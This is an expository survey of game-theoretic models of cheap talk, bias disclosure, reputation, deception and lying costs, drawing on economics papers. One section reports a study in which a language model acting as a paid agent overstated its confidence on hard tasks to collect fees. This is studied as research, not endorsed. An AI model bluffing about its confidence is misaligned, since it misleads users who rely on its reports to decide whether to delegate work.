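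The number 0.69 comes from the aligned analyst's choice at the cutoff. There, he must be indifferent between reporting the exact state and saying "buy", so "buy" must lead to an action equal to the cutoff itself. If a share p of analysts are biased, the average state after "buy" equals the cutoff when the cutoff is

1 / (1 + √p)

The investor's highest action is 0.69 when p = 0.2, and only 0.91 even when p = 0.01. An aligned analyst who sees a state of 0.95 can therefore raise the investor's action, but not all the way to 0.95. If "strong buy" led to a higher action than "buy", every biased analyst would switch to "strong buy", including those who had seen a state near zero. The investor can believe a report that the state is exactly 0.2, because no biased analyst wants the investor to act on 0.2.

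In this case, an exact report proves that the analyst is aligned, and "buy" raises the chance that he is biased from 0.20 to 0.45. The investor's expected loss falls from 0.083 under babbling to about 0.032, which is close to her loss with an adviser known to have a bias of 0.1.

The bad news is precise only because the biased analysts are so biased. An analyst with a bias of only 0.1 who sees 0.2 would like the investor to act on 0.3, so he would copy the report of an aligned analyst who had seen 0.3. With a bias this small, exact reports are not credible even at the bottom of the scale. Reports in broad categories can still be credible, and Morgan and Stocken show that rankings like those brokerages commonly use arise in equilibrium.

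### When the bias could go either way

A sender with bias b wants the action θ + b in state θ, so an unbiased sender in state 0.7 wants the same action as a sender with a bias of 0.3 in state 0.4. Calderón Sánchez (2009) uses this in *Cheap talk con incertidumbre en las preferencias del experto* to show that senders with the same θ + b lead the receiver to the same action in equilibrium. The receiver learns roughly how large the sum is but has to guess how much of it is bias.

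He works out the case where the state θ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the bias b is independently uniform between −1 and 1. In the equilibrium with two messages, the sender says "high" if θ + b is at least ½, and the receiver chooses 7/12 after "high" and 5/12 after "low". The receiver learns more about the sender's bias than about the state, because hearing "high" raises the expected bias from 0 to 0.46 but the expected state only from 0.50 to 0.58.

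The most informative equilibrium has just three messages. The sender uses the middle one when θ + b is between about 0.456 and 0.544. Every state is equally likely to produce a sum in that range, so the receiver learns nothing about the state from this message. The receiver does learn about the bias, because the message rules out any bias larger than about 0.54 in either direction.

### Why compulsory disclosure can reduce communication

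Li and Madarasz (2008), in *When mandatory disclosure hurts*, find that in many situations both the adviser and the receiver do better if the adviser's bias stays hidden. Disclosure is still an obvious remedy for the trouble hidden biases cause, and some American rules require it. Li and Liu (2022), in *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest*, mention rules that require doctors to disclose financial interests in drug manufacturers and investment advisers to disclose conflicts of interest to clients.

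Suppose the state is uniform and the adviser's bias is either +0.3 or −0.3, with equal probability. If the adviser has to disclose the direction, the only equilibrium is babbling, since 0.3 is more than a quarter of the scale. If the direction stays hidden, an equilibrium with two messages exists. The upward-biased adviser says "high" in states above 0.2, and the downward-biased adviser says it above 0.8. The receiver chooses 0.66 after "high" and 0.34 after "low".

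| | Expected loss, direction disclosed | Expected loss, direction hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 0.083 | 0.058 |
| Adviser | 0.173 | 0.090 |

When the receiver knows that the bias is upward, "low" can come only from states very close to 0, so the receiver would choose almost 0 after "low" and about 0.5 after "high". An adviser in state 0 wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.5, so even that adviser says "high" and the messages convey nothing. When the direction is hidden, "low" also comes from downward-biased advisers in states as high as 0.8. This raises the receiver's action after "low" to 0.34, close to the 0.3 that an upward-biased adviser in state 0 wants. The positive result holds because the receiver doesn't know the bias, so each kind of adviser benefits from using the same messages as the other.

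The adviser's message partly reveals the direction of its bias. An upward-biased adviser says "high" in 80% of states and a downward-biased one in 20%, so a receiver who hears "high" raises the probability of an upward bias from 0.5 to 0.8. Communication works because the receiver learns about the bias at the same time as the state, not beforehand. Li and Madarasz identify other settings in which equilibrium messages reveal the bias and communication is still possible, although mandatory disclosure of the bias would prevent communication.

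Hiding the bias mainly helps the more biased type communicate precisely, but it can also help the less biased type if the two are biased in different directions. The benefit is limited. In the example, the receiver's two actions move closer together as the bias grows and meet when it reaches half the scale.

The case against disclosure is weaker when experts can't lie. Li and Liu study experts who can prove the state or stay silent, but who sometimes don't know it. If experts always know the state, disclosing their bias helps the receiver, because silence becomes more suspicious and experts reveal more. If experts are often uninformed and their biases are small, disclosure hurts the receiver. A receiver who knows that a silent expert has an upward bias suspects bad news and chooses a low action, which is a mistake when the expert is silent because it knows nothing. In *The Roles of Reputation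 and Transparency on the Behavior of Biased Experts*, Bourjade and Jullien (2011) model experts who care about their reputations, and likewise find that revealing how strong an expert's bias is doesn't always improve its reports.

### Asking one expert, and asking two

If a regulator can't verify an expert's bias, the expert's disclosure of it is also cheap talk. *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024) adds a stage in which the expert announces its bias before learning the state. The receiver then interprets the expert's later advice in light of that announcement. The bias is either small or large, and in the paper's examples it is always upward.

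With one expert, they prove that no equilibrium reveals the bias unless the receiver ignores the later advice whatever the expert announces. For example, if the bias is either 1/6 or 1/5 and the receiver knows which, the most informative equilibrium has two intervals. The table gives the expert's expected loss. An expert who has lied about its bias will also change the state at which it switches from "low" to "high", and the losses account for this.

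| Expert's true bias | Receiver believes it is 1/6 | Receiver believes it is 1/5 | Receiver ignores the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.111 |
| 1/5 | 0.088 | 0.101 | 0.123 |

Both experts want the receiver to believe they have the smaller bias, so both claim it. If the receiver ignored anyone who claimed the smaller bias, both would claim the larger one. They rank the receiver's responses in the same order, which is the same obstacle as before.

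If the receiver offers a more detailed partition to an expert who admits to the large bias than to one who claims the small bias, the two experts may rank the responses differently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' proof covers this case too. An expert with a large bias who passes for one with a small bias can say "high" in more states than the receiver expects, which raises the average action. This makes the response to "my bias is small" relatively more attractive to the expert with the large bias. So if the experts disagree about which response is better, each would rather pass for the other. Letting the receiver choose between partitions by lottery doesn't solve the problem.

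Later advice can still reveal something about the bias, but not much when the two biases are this close. In an example with one expert who may have either bias, the two types of expert send the same messages but switch from "low" to "high" at different states, about 0.15 and 0.11. Hearing "low" reduces the probability that the expert has the larger bias from 0.60 to about 0.54.

Two experts competing for one job can both reveal their biases truthfully. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' example, the biases are again 1/6 and 1/5. If the experts make the same announcement, the receiver picks one at random and they play the two-interval equilibrium for the announced bias. If the announcements differ, the receiver hires the expert who claims the smaller bias but ignores that expert's advice. An expert who isn't hired suffers a loss of 0.123.

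Each expert now wants to make the same announcement as its rival, because the receiver listens only when they match. An expert with the larger bias who claims the smaller one gains if its rival has the smaller bias and loses if its rival has the larger one, so it does best to be honest if at least 61% of experts have the larger bias. An expert with the smaller bias stays honest as long as this share is below about 81%, since by claiming the larger bias it would lose any chance of the job if its rival had the smaller one. This setup relaxes the assumption that the receiver's response depends only on what one sender says. An expert doesn't know what its rival will announce, so each announcement is a gamble, and the two kinds of expert rank the gambles differently.

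Honesty about bias leaves the receiver worse off here. If 70% of experts have the larger bias, the two experts' announcements differ 42% of the time, and the receiver discards their advice whenever they do. Its expected loss is 0.069, compared with about 0.057 if it had listened to one expert without asking about bias.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues try to fix this by letting the receiver commit to a public lottery over whom to hire and then use the advice in every case. They say that, in an example with biases of 0.072 and 0.2, the receiver does better than it could without announcements, but the example doesn't seem to work. Their comparison assumes that the game without announcements has at most two messages. By their own condition, this holds only when the larger bias has a probability above about 0.118, and the example uses probabilities between 0.068 and 0.092. At a probability of 0.08,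 a three-message equilibrium without announcements gives the receiver a loss of about 0.0261, which is smaller than the 0.0269 with announcements. Competition can make experts honest about their biases, but a better example is needed to show whether the receiver gains from this honesty.

Bourjade and Jullien find that competition from a second expert gives the first a stronger incentive to report truthfully when their reports are public.

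### When voters prefer a candidate who admits disagreement

Candidates for office seem to face the original obstacle. They all want to win, and voters prefer a politician who shares their views, so every candidate has a reason to claim to share them. Kartik and Van Weelden (2017), in *Informative Cheap Talk in Elections*, show why some candidates may still admit that their views differ from voters'.

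In the model, the winner of the election learns something about the state of the world and then chooses a policy. Politicians care about holding office, about policy, and about their reputation for sharing the voter's preferences. If the voter is unsure of a politician's preferences, he therefore has a reason to pander by choosing policies that a politician who shares the voter's preferences would be more likely to choose, even when a different policy would fit the facts better. A politician known to disagree with the voter has no such reputation to protect, so he responds more to the facts, though he sometimes follows his own preferences against the voter's.

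If reputation matters enough, the voter can be better off with the second politician. Kartik and Van Weelden give the example of Richard Nixon's visit to China. Nixon was a known anti-communist, and he may have served voters better than a more moderate president who worried about looking soft on communism. The voter would still prefer a politician she knew agreed with her to either of these two, so her welfare falls and then rises as she becomes more confident that the politician shares her preferences.

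In the equilibrium that Kartik and Van Weelden describe, candidates who share the voter's preferences always say so, while those who don't sometimes claim to and sometimes admit the truth. The voter is indifferent between a candidate who admits disagreement and one who claims agreement, because the claim leaves her unsure. Seeming aligned therefore doesn't get a candidate a better response. For example, if half of all candidates agree with her and half of the rest admit that they don't, a claim of agreement raises the probability that a candidate agrees with her from 1/2 to 2/3, while an admission proves disagreement.

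An admission also changes what the candidate does after winning. By giving up the reputation for agreement, he frees himself from the pressure to pander, which benefits him. The result relaxes the assumption that the receiver always responds better to a sender who seems more likely to be aligned. According to Kartik and Van Weelden, an earlier model by Harrington relaxes a different assumption, that candidates want to win whatever the public thinks. In Harrington's model, candidates don't know what voters want and can reveal their own views if they would rather hold office when the public supports their preferred policy. This fails when candidates care mostly about winning.

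Informative campaigns don't always help the voter. Pandering increases and then decreases as she becomes more confident that the winner agrees with her. If she starts out fairly sure that candidates disagree with her, a claim of agreement makes her less sure, and the winner panders more than he would have without a campaign. For a range of more favourable starting beliefs, the same claim reduces pandering and she benefits. Kartik and Van Weelden also find that stronger concern for reputation widens both the range of starting beliefs for which candidates' statements are informative and the range for which they benefit the voter. Politicians who worry more about their reputations therefore have more reason to admit before the election that they disagree with voters.

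## What repeated advice reveals about a sender

Suppose the sender from the one-round example, who is aligned with probability 0.80 and otherwise always says "high", advises the same receiver five times. Each round has its own state, which is high or low with equal probability and independent of the states in other rounds. The receiver never learns whether any report was true.

An aligned sender says "high" five times running only if all five states are high, which has a probability of 1/32. A biased sender does so every time. After five "high" reports, the chance of bias is therefore

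0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/32) ≈ 0.89

| Round | Chance of bias before the report | Receiver's action after "high" | Chance of bias after "high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

As in the one-round example, a single "low" in any round proves that the sender is aligned. Too little variation is the warning sign here, so a receiver who distrusted senders for changing their advice would be distrusting aligned ones.

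The variation to expect in reports depends on how much the state varies. If 80% of states were high, five "high" reports would raise the chance of bias only to 0.43. If the state never changed between rounds, five reports would be no better evidence than one, and the chance would stay at 0.33.

### A biased sender who expects the inference

These figures rest on the assumption that biased senders ignore what the receiver is learning about them. A biased sender who says "high" in all five rounds gets the actions in the table, which add up to 3.41. If it says "low" in the first round, the receiver chooses 0 in that round but then trusts it completely and chooses 1 in each of the other four, for a total of 4. Always saying "high" is therefore not an equilibrium strategy over five equally important rounds. With three rounds or fewer, always saying "high" still gives the sender a higher total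 than an early "low".

A shorter game, with two rounds, shows how much the inference weakens. Suppose the second round matters ten times as much as the first to every sender. In one equilibrium, aligned senders report truthfully, while biased senders say "low" about 32% of the time in the first round, whatever the state, and always say "high" in the second. A biased sender is indifferent between the two messages in the first round because saying "low" instead of "high" lowers the first action by 0.80 but raises the second, which matters ten times as much, by 0.08. A first-round "low" lowers the probability that the sender is biased from 0.20 to only 0.14, and a "high" raises it to only 0.25.

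If biased senders said "low" half the time, as aligned senders do, the first report would reveal nothing about bias. But then saying "low" would earn no extra trust, so biased senders would have no reason to say it. In this example, imitation therefore makes the first report weaker evidence about bias, but the report is still informative.

### Telling the truth in order to lie later

A receiver who learns the state after each round can judge the sender by its accuracy. In Sobel's 1985 model of this situation, the untrustworthy sender's interests are opposed to the receiver's, so it wants the low action in the high state and the high action in the low state. It tells the truth for a time to build credibility and then uses that credibility to make a lie believable. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the same sequence in advisers, who typically build trust before exploiting it, which destroys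 trust from then on.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, illustrate the tactic with the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network in the Second World War. German counter-intelligence captured some of its radio transmitters and went on sending Moscow accurate and important information, apparently so that Moscow would believe a false message at a key moment. (The plan didn't quite succeed, because the network's captured leader managed to warn Moscow.)

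Their formal game shares several features with Sobel's. Aligned senders always tell the truth. The receiver chooses an action between 0 and 1, and an opposed sender earns the squared distance between that action and the state, multiplied by the importance of the round. The receiver does best to choose an action whose distance from the message equals the probability that the message is a lie. A first lie proves that the sender is opposed. From then on, the sender reports at random, the receiver always chooses ½, and the sender earns a quarter of each round's importance.

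Suppose 20% of senders are opposed, there are five rounds, and the last is five times as important as each of the others. If the receiver believes the first four reports, an opposed sender who lies in round 1 earns 1 in that round and 2 over the remaining rounds, for a total of 3. A sender who first lies in round 2, 3 or 4 earns less. If the sender waits until round 5, the receiver stays 0.2 away from the message, so the lie earns 5 × 0.8² = 3.2. Waiting is therefore best, and there is an equilibrium in which every opposed sender tells the truth four times and then lies.

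The receiver learns nothing about the sender from those four true reports. Both kinds of sender were certain to tell the truth, so the chance of facing an opposed one is still 0.20 when the important round begins. A true report is evidence of alignment only if an opposed sender might have lied. For example, if there are two rounds and the second is only twice as important as the first, an opposed sender lies in the first about 23% of the time. A true report in that round then reduces the chance that the sender is opposed from 0.20 to 0.16. If an opposed sender might tell its first lie in any of several rounds, then in equilibrium it must expect to do equally well whichever of those rounds it chooses.

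### When honest mistakes look like lies

One false report exposes the sender in this game only because an aligned sender never makes mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to senders with noisy information, such as insiders and market "gurus" whose announcements move asset prices. Because an honest forecast can also turn out wrong, the public has trouble learning whether announcements are honest, and an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

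Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that every sender's information is right 75% of the time, and that the 20% of senders who are opposed lie in half of all rounds. An aligned sender's reports are then wrong a quarter of the time and an opposed sender's half the time. One wrong report raises the chance of facing an opposed sender from 0.20 to 0.33. If the senders' information were always right, it would raise that chance to 1. After two wrong reports and two right ones, the chance is 0.31. Errors in the information also hide some lies, since a sender who reverses mistaken information reports the truth.

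A long record would still distinguish senders with such fixed habits, but an opportunist can choose when to lie and rebuild its reputation in between. Benabou and Laroque conclude that restrictions on insider trading may be needed where the public can't easily verify truthfulness. These restrictions reduce the insider's incentive to mislead and don't require anyone to detect a lie.

### When an aligned adviser hides the truth

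Aligned senders have been honest in all these models, but concern for their reputation can lead them to hide their views too. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba and didn't want to seem soft on communism. If she gave her real opinion, listeners might discount her advice on everything else, so she may suppress it even if she cares only about good policy.

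Morris's model has two rounds. In each, the adviser sees a signal that is right with a known probability above one half and reports "high" or "low", and the receiver learns the true state after acting. Each type of adviser, aligned or biased, has the same preferences as in the one-round example. In the second round the adviser has no reputation left to protect, so in the informative equilibrium each type also behaves as it did in that example.

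The table applies Morris's formulas to an adviser who is aligned with probability 0.80 and whose signal is right 75% of the time. It assumes that aligned advisers are honest in the first round and that biased advisers care equally about both rounds. Under these assumptions, biased advisers always say "high".

| First-round report | State | Chance that the adviser is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| "low" | either | 1.00 |
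| "high" | high | 0.75 |
| "high" | low | 0.50 |

Saying "high" damages the adviser's reputation even when she turns out to be right, while saying "low" improves it even when she is wrong. Morris proves that "high" does this damage in every informative equilibrium, because biased advisers must say "high" more often than aligned ones. If they said it less often, biased advisers would get both a better reputation and a higher action by saying "high", so they would all switch to it.

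An aligned adviser who sees a high signal therefore has to weigh a better decision now against more influence later. With the numbers above, she stays honest unless the second decision matters to her about 34 times as much as the first. Morris notes that concern for reputation stops an adviser from conveying any information only when the current decision is relatively unimportant.

Once aligned advisers begin to say "low" after high signals, their reasons for doing so grow stronger. "High" comes from a biased adviser more often, so saying it does more damage to an adviser's reputation. "Low" now follows both signals, so it influences the receiver less, and a false "low" does less harm to the current decision. Biased advisers also have less reason to say "high", because they lose more trust by saying it and the receiver hardly believes it. If the second round matters enough to aligned advisers,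 the first round has only a babbling equilibrium, in which the receiver learns about neither the state nor the adviser's bias.

Reputation can also help the receiver. Biased advisers sometimes say "low" to gain trust, which makes their advice less one-sided. The receiver also learns whom to trust in the second round. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the loss from aligned advisers' silence. When the loss is larger, the receiver would do better by committing in advance to ignore what first-round advice reveals about bias.

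The result depends on the untrustworthy adviser being biased in one known direction. If that adviser's interests are instead opposed to the receiver's, as in Sobel's model, an honest report never makes an aligned adviser look worse, and there is always an equilibrium in which the aligned adviser tells the truth. The result also depends on advisers observing the state with noise. If they know the state perfectly and the receiver later learns it, the receiver can treat any false report as proof of bias, and all advisers can be honest in equilibrium if they care enough about the second round.

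### Why some lies help the receiver

In *Good Lies*, Pavesi and Scotti (2019) study a decision maker who is unsure of an expert's ability as well as her bias. The expert gives advice in two rounds. After the first, the decision maker sees whether the expert was right and decides whether to keep her. If every expert reports her information honestly, the decision maker learns as much as possible about ability but nothing about bias, because biased and unbiased experts behave identically.

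Suppose again that experts' information is right 75% of the time on average and a fifth of them are biased towards "high". If everyone is honest, a correct recommendation leaves the chance that an expert is biased at 0.20. If biased experts instead report "high" after half of their low signals, they are right only 62.5% of the time, so a correct recommendation lowers that chance to 0.17 and a wrong one raises it to 0.27. The decision maker still learns the same amount about the ability of unbiased experts, since they remain honest. The first decision is worse, but the expert who keeps her job after a correct recommendation is more likely to be unbiased.

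Pavesi and Scotti prove that this kind of misreporting, in which only biased experts lie, always improves the decision maker's choice of whom to keep. If only unbiased experts lie, to prove their integrity, the choice never improves, because their lies make it harder to keep an expert who is both able and unbiased. If both lie, the choice improves only if biased experts lie more than unbiased ones.

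The receiver gains overall only if later decisions matter enough to outweigh the bad advice given now. These equilibria also require experts to care only mildly about their careers. Stronger career concerns lead to honest reporting, which can leave the receiver worse off because it hides who is biased. Morris, by contrast, finds that strong reputational concerns end communication. Pavesi and Scotti show that informative equilibria always exist under strong concerns if experts' ability is also uncertain, which suggests that Morris's result depends on bias being the only uncertainty.

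### Choosing between an expert and an uninformed rival

An overseer with no record to consult can sometimes compare two senders on the same question. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) models a judge who must choose between an expert who knows the state and a "quack" who knows nothing about it. Both want only to be chosen. The state is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. Both send their messages simultaneously, and the judge compares the messages with a private signal that differs from the state by at most a known margin.

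In the judge's best equilibrium, the expert reports the truth and the quack draws a number at random from the whole scale. The quack's messages then vary exactly as much as the expert's, so neither speaker's message is suspicious in itself, but only the expert's messages follow the state. A speaker whose message differs from the judge's signal by more than the margin must be the quack. If both messages are within the margin, each speaker is equally likely to be the expert.

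The judge then favours the more extreme message. With a margin of ½, a quack who says 0 is plausible half the time, while one who says 1 is plausible only a quarter of the time. If the judge tossed a coin between plausible messages, quacks would keep to the middle of the scale. In equilibrium, when the quack's message is plausible, the judge instead chooses the quack about 42% of the time if the message is 0 and about 83% of the time if it is 1. Either message gives the quack a 21% chance of being chosen overall, so the quack has no reason to avoid extremes. Lying can only reduce the expert's chance of being chosen, and the judge picks the expert 79% of the time.

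Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other form of debate would let the judge do better, even if she could commit to its rules. But the judge is indifferent whenever both messages are plausible, so she has no positive reason to apply the rule that disciplines the speakers. Their main application is to people comparing answers from two AI chatbots, only one of which has the information needed. In the benchmark model, the uninformed chatbot's false answers have the same distribution as true ones. If some states are more common than others, or the judge already favours one speaker, the uninformed speaker may avoid extreme claims and move towards answers the judge is more likely to find plausible.

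### When the sender reports its own confidence

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study a user who decides whether to do a task herself or pay an AI agent a smaller fee to attempt it. The agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low and reports which. An honest agent reports truthfully, while a strategic one chooses its report to collect fees over two rounds. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how able it is. A more able agent more often gets tasks it can do. The user can find out whether the agent would succeed only by delegating the task.

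Strategic agents never report honestly in an equilibrium where the report affects their earnings. If they did, every "high confidence" report would come from an easy task, and the user would blame any failure on bad luck. A strategic agent facing a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose no trust by failing.

How often it bluffs depends on what a failure would cost. If the user would still trust the agent after a failure, it always claims high confidence. Where one failure would end that trust but a success would preserve it, the agent weighs today's fee against the chance of losing tomorrow's. For example, if hard tasks succeed 15% of the time, a bluff fails 85% of the time, so the agent always bluffs if today's fee is worth more than 85% of tomorrow's. Below that threshold it bluffs only some of the time. (This assumes a user who delegates only after a "high"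 report.)

A strategic agent may also understate its confidence on an easy task, but only if the user thinks honest agents are a minority. Otherwise, the user still takes "high" as a sign of an easy task, because honest agents use it that way, and an agent that says "low" loses work.

Arghal and colleagues also put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, so that any false report reflected its response to incentives and not a misjudgement of its ability. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks and 98% of the easy ones. Where the theory predicts that it should always bluff, it bluffed about 72% of the time. It may have bluffed less than predicted because its payoff estimates were too pessimistic. On average it put the chance that the user would delegate after a "high" report at 0.68, when she was certain to do so, and it also underestimated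 how well its reputation would survive a failure.

With real multiple-choice mathematics questions, the model had to judge its own chance of success. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points when the researchers asked for it directly, and by 19 points in the game. In the game, the average difference in confidence between correct and incorrect answers also fell from 28.5 points to 13.9, which made the model's reports less useful for telling them apart.

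Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who took the reports from the simpler experiment at face value would lose 68% of what she could gain by delegating to an honest agent. If she knew exactly how the agent misreports, she would recover less than a third of that loss, because when the agent reports both easy and hard tasks as "high", she can't tell them apart. The user in these calculations is a computed Bayesian rule, so the figures don't measure how real people would respond.

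## What makes an unverifiable claim credible

The AI agent in the last example could bluff because it lost no more by claiming high confidence on a hard task than on an easy one. When every sender wants the same response, a claim can distinguish them only if some would lose more than others by making it, or can't make it at all.

### Signals that cost some senders more

Sobel traces the standard theory of costly signals to Michael Spence's example of a worker who knows her own ability and an employer who sees only her education. Suppose an able worker is worth 100 to the employer and a less able one 60. Suppose also that competition makes the employer pay what he thinks a worker is worth. A year of education costs the able worker 10 and the less able worker 20, and teaches neither anything useful.

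If the employer pays 100 to anyone with two years of education and 60 to everyone else, an able worker ends up with 80 if she studies and 60 if she doesn't. A less able worker ends up with 60 either way, so she has no reason to study. Any requirement between two and four years separates the two. This works only if each extra year costs less for the able worker, who gains from being identified. If a year cost both of them 20, any amount of education worth getting for one would be worth getting for the other, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

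The same condition applies to signals about bias. Offering free returns costs a salesperson little if he recommends the right machines, and much more if he pushes machine A on everyone. Unlike a denial of bias, the offer can therefore distinguish the two kinds of salesperson.

Separation can be very wasteful. Sobel notes that the least signalling needed to separate the types depends on which types exist, not on how common they are. If only one worker in a hundred were less able, an employer who ignored education would pay everyone 99.6, but able workers in the separating equilibrium would still spend 20 on education to earn 100. Sobel suggests that an equilibrium without this spending may be more plausible when less able workers are that rare.

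### Proof, and why silence becomes bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied senders who can prove what they know or withhold it, but can't lie. Suppose each washing machine has a certified test grade from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely, and the seller wants the customer to think the grade is high. Showing the certificate is free.

If every seller stayed silent, the customer would expect a grade of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would show their certificates. Silence would then come only from grades 1, 2 and 3, which average 2, so the seller with a 3 would show his too. The average would fall to 1.5, so the seller with a 2 would also show his. Only the seller with a 1 has nothing to gain from showing his certificate, so the customer concludes from silence that the grade is 1. This is called the unravelling argument, and it also applies to vague claims. If a seller proves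 only that the grade is "at least 3", the customer should assume that it is 3, because a seller with a 4 would have proved "at least 4".

The customer learns as much as Spence's employer does, and nobody spends anything. But the argument holds only if she knows that the seller has a certificate and whether he wants to raise or lower her estimate. Sobel adds that the customer and seller must also rank the grades in the same order.

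### When lying has a price

Many claims fall between cheap talk and proof. A manager can inflate a profit figure, but he has to spend time making the accounts consistent, and an auditor may catch him. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds deterrents of this kind to Crawford and Sobel's model. The deterrent can also be a plain dislike of lying, which laboratory games try to measure.

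The simplest case has no upper or lower limit on the state or the message. A message m now has a literal meaning, "the state is m", and the sender's loss is

(a − θ − b)² + k(m − θ)²

where k measures how expensive it is to lie. Suppose the receiver subtracts a fixed amount c from every report, so that a = m − c, and let d = m − θ be the sender's exaggeration. The loss becomes (d − c − b)² + kd², which is smallest when

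d = (b + c) / (1 + k)

The receiver recovers the state exactly if she subtracts what the sender adds. Setting c = d gives d = b/k.

With b = 0.1 and k = 0.5, the sender overstates every state by 0.2. If the state is 0.4, it reports 0.6 and the receiver chooses 0.4. The sender would prefer 0.5 and could get it by reporting 0.7, but this would raise its lying cost from 0.02 to 0.045 and reduce its loss from the action by only 0.01. In cheap talk there is no lying cost to offset that reduction, so the receiver could find no stable amount to subtract.

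The sender can't do better by being honest either. If the sender reported 0.4, the receiver would still subtract 0.2, and the sender's loss would rise from 0.03 to 0.09. The sender therefore exaggerates at a loss without deceiving anyone, much as the able worker pays for an education that teaches her nothing. A weaker penalty for lying increases the loss. The sender's total loss is b² + b²/k, so cutting k from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the exaggeration from 0.2 to 2 and the loss from 0.03 to 0.21.

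When the report rises by 0.1, the receiver can conclude that the state has risen by 0.1. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2004) sketches a proof that a fully revealing equilibrium exists for any positive lying cost, however small, when states and reports are unbounded.

A possibly credulous receiver has a similar effect to a lying cost, because a sender that exaggerates too much will push a credulous receiver past the action the sender wants. Kartik shows that the two problems have the same mathematical form. In the unbounded case, a sender that thinks the receiver is credulous with probability q overstates by b/q, so it exaggerates more when credulous receivers are rarer. With b = 0.1 and q = 1/3, it overstates by 0.3.

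### Why reports bunch at the top of the scale

Most scales have a maximum, which limits how far a sender can exaggerate. If the state and the message must both lie between 0 and 1, a sender in state 1 can't overstate at all. Kartik proves that no equilibrium in which senders in higher states send higher messages can reveal every state. He focuses on equilibria in which senders below a cutoff reveal the state through inflated reports, while all those above it claim the maximum.

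A sender in state 0 tells the truth, because the receiver can't think the state is any lower. A sender in a slightly higher state has to overstate by enough that the sender in state 0 won't copy the message, and the same applies to each higher state in turn. The exaggeration grows towards b/k as the state rises. With a uniform state, b = 0.1 and k = 0.5, senders would run out of messages at a state of about 0.80. They stop sending distinct messages before that, at about 0.76, where the sender is indifferent between claiming 0.96 and joining those who claim 1.

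| State | Message | Receiver's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.76 to 1 | 1 | 0.88 |

The same change in the message can therefore mean different things on different parts of the scale. When the message moves from 0.50 to 0.80, the receiver learns exactly how far the state has risen. When it moves from 0.95 to 1, she raises her action by 0.13, although the state may have risen by only 0.01 or by as much as 0.25. If the sender claims 1 twice, the two states could be almost a quarter of the scale apart.

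The receiver's expected loss is still only about 0.0012, compared with 0.031 in the best cheap-talk equilibrium with the same bias. If she let the sender choose the action, she would lose b², or 0.01. She should therefore delegate the decision under cheap talk, but keep it if lying lowers the sender's payoff this much. Kartik proves that keeping the decision is better for her than delegating it whenever k is at least ¼ and the bias is below 3/16, and his numerical results extend this to larger biases.

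Lying costs also make communication possible when the bias b is ¼ or more, which is too large for cheap talk to be informative. Kartik's equilibria are informative as long as b is less than k + ¼.

He then lets the sender stay silent at no cost, and assumes a bias so large that the sender always wants the receiver to think the state is as high as possible. If the receiver treats silence as a sign of the lowest state, no sender gains by staying silent. Reports approach the truth as k grows, and the outcome approaches that of verifiable disclosure. As k shrinks to zero, every sender claims the highest state, so the receiver learns nothing from the claim.

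### Combining a formal report with free comments

Senders often combine messages that take effort to distort with messages that don't. Kartik's 2004 paper describes a sales agent who files a demand forecast, which takes work to distort, and can add a casual remark such as "I hope I haven't over-forecasted as usual." If distorting the forecast takes little enough work, every agent may file the same extreme forecast, and the manager may learn only from the remarks. Identical formal reports are therefore weak evidence that communication has failed.

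*Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) compares a mixture of costly and free messages with each kind alone. In the model, the sender incurs a cost for moving its report away from a private reference point, such as the output of an analyst's own valuation model. This reference point may differ from the true state. The sender can also attach a free label such as "buy" or "hold". The receiver infers a higher value from the same price target when the label is "buy" than when it is "hold".

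The mixture works best when the bias is moderate. In Bertomeu's numerical example, the state is normally distributed with variance 1, the reference point equals the state plus independent noise of the same variance, the bias is ½ and the reporting cost is 1. Two free labels alone leave the receiver with about 66% of the original variance, and the report alone leaves 28%. Both players do better with the mixture than with the labels or the report alone.

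When the bias is small enough, Bertomeu proves that both players do best with labels alone, next best with the mixture, and worst with the report alone. The report alone always carries some noise from the reference point, even if the players agree completely. Labels alone become very fine as the bias shrinks. Adding a report to fine labels gives the receiver little extra detail and makes the higher of two neighbouring labels more attractive to a sender on the boundary between them. The labels then have to become coarser to remain credible, which loses more detail than the report adds. When the bias is so large that labels carry no information, the mixture is no better than the report alone.

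These results assume that the sender chooses the label before seeing its reference point. An analyst who runs the valuation model first could pick the label to suit the result, and Bertomeu shows that simple ordered labels no longer work in that case. He proves the ranking at small bias but supports the mixture at moderate bias only with a worked example.

Forcing senders to stay closer to the reference point can make reports less informative. In the same example without labels, a sender that always reported its reference point exactly would leave the receiver with 50% of the variance, rather than 28%. A sender that can depart from the reference point partly corrects it when it is too high or too low, because the sender knows the state.

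### When only deception is costly

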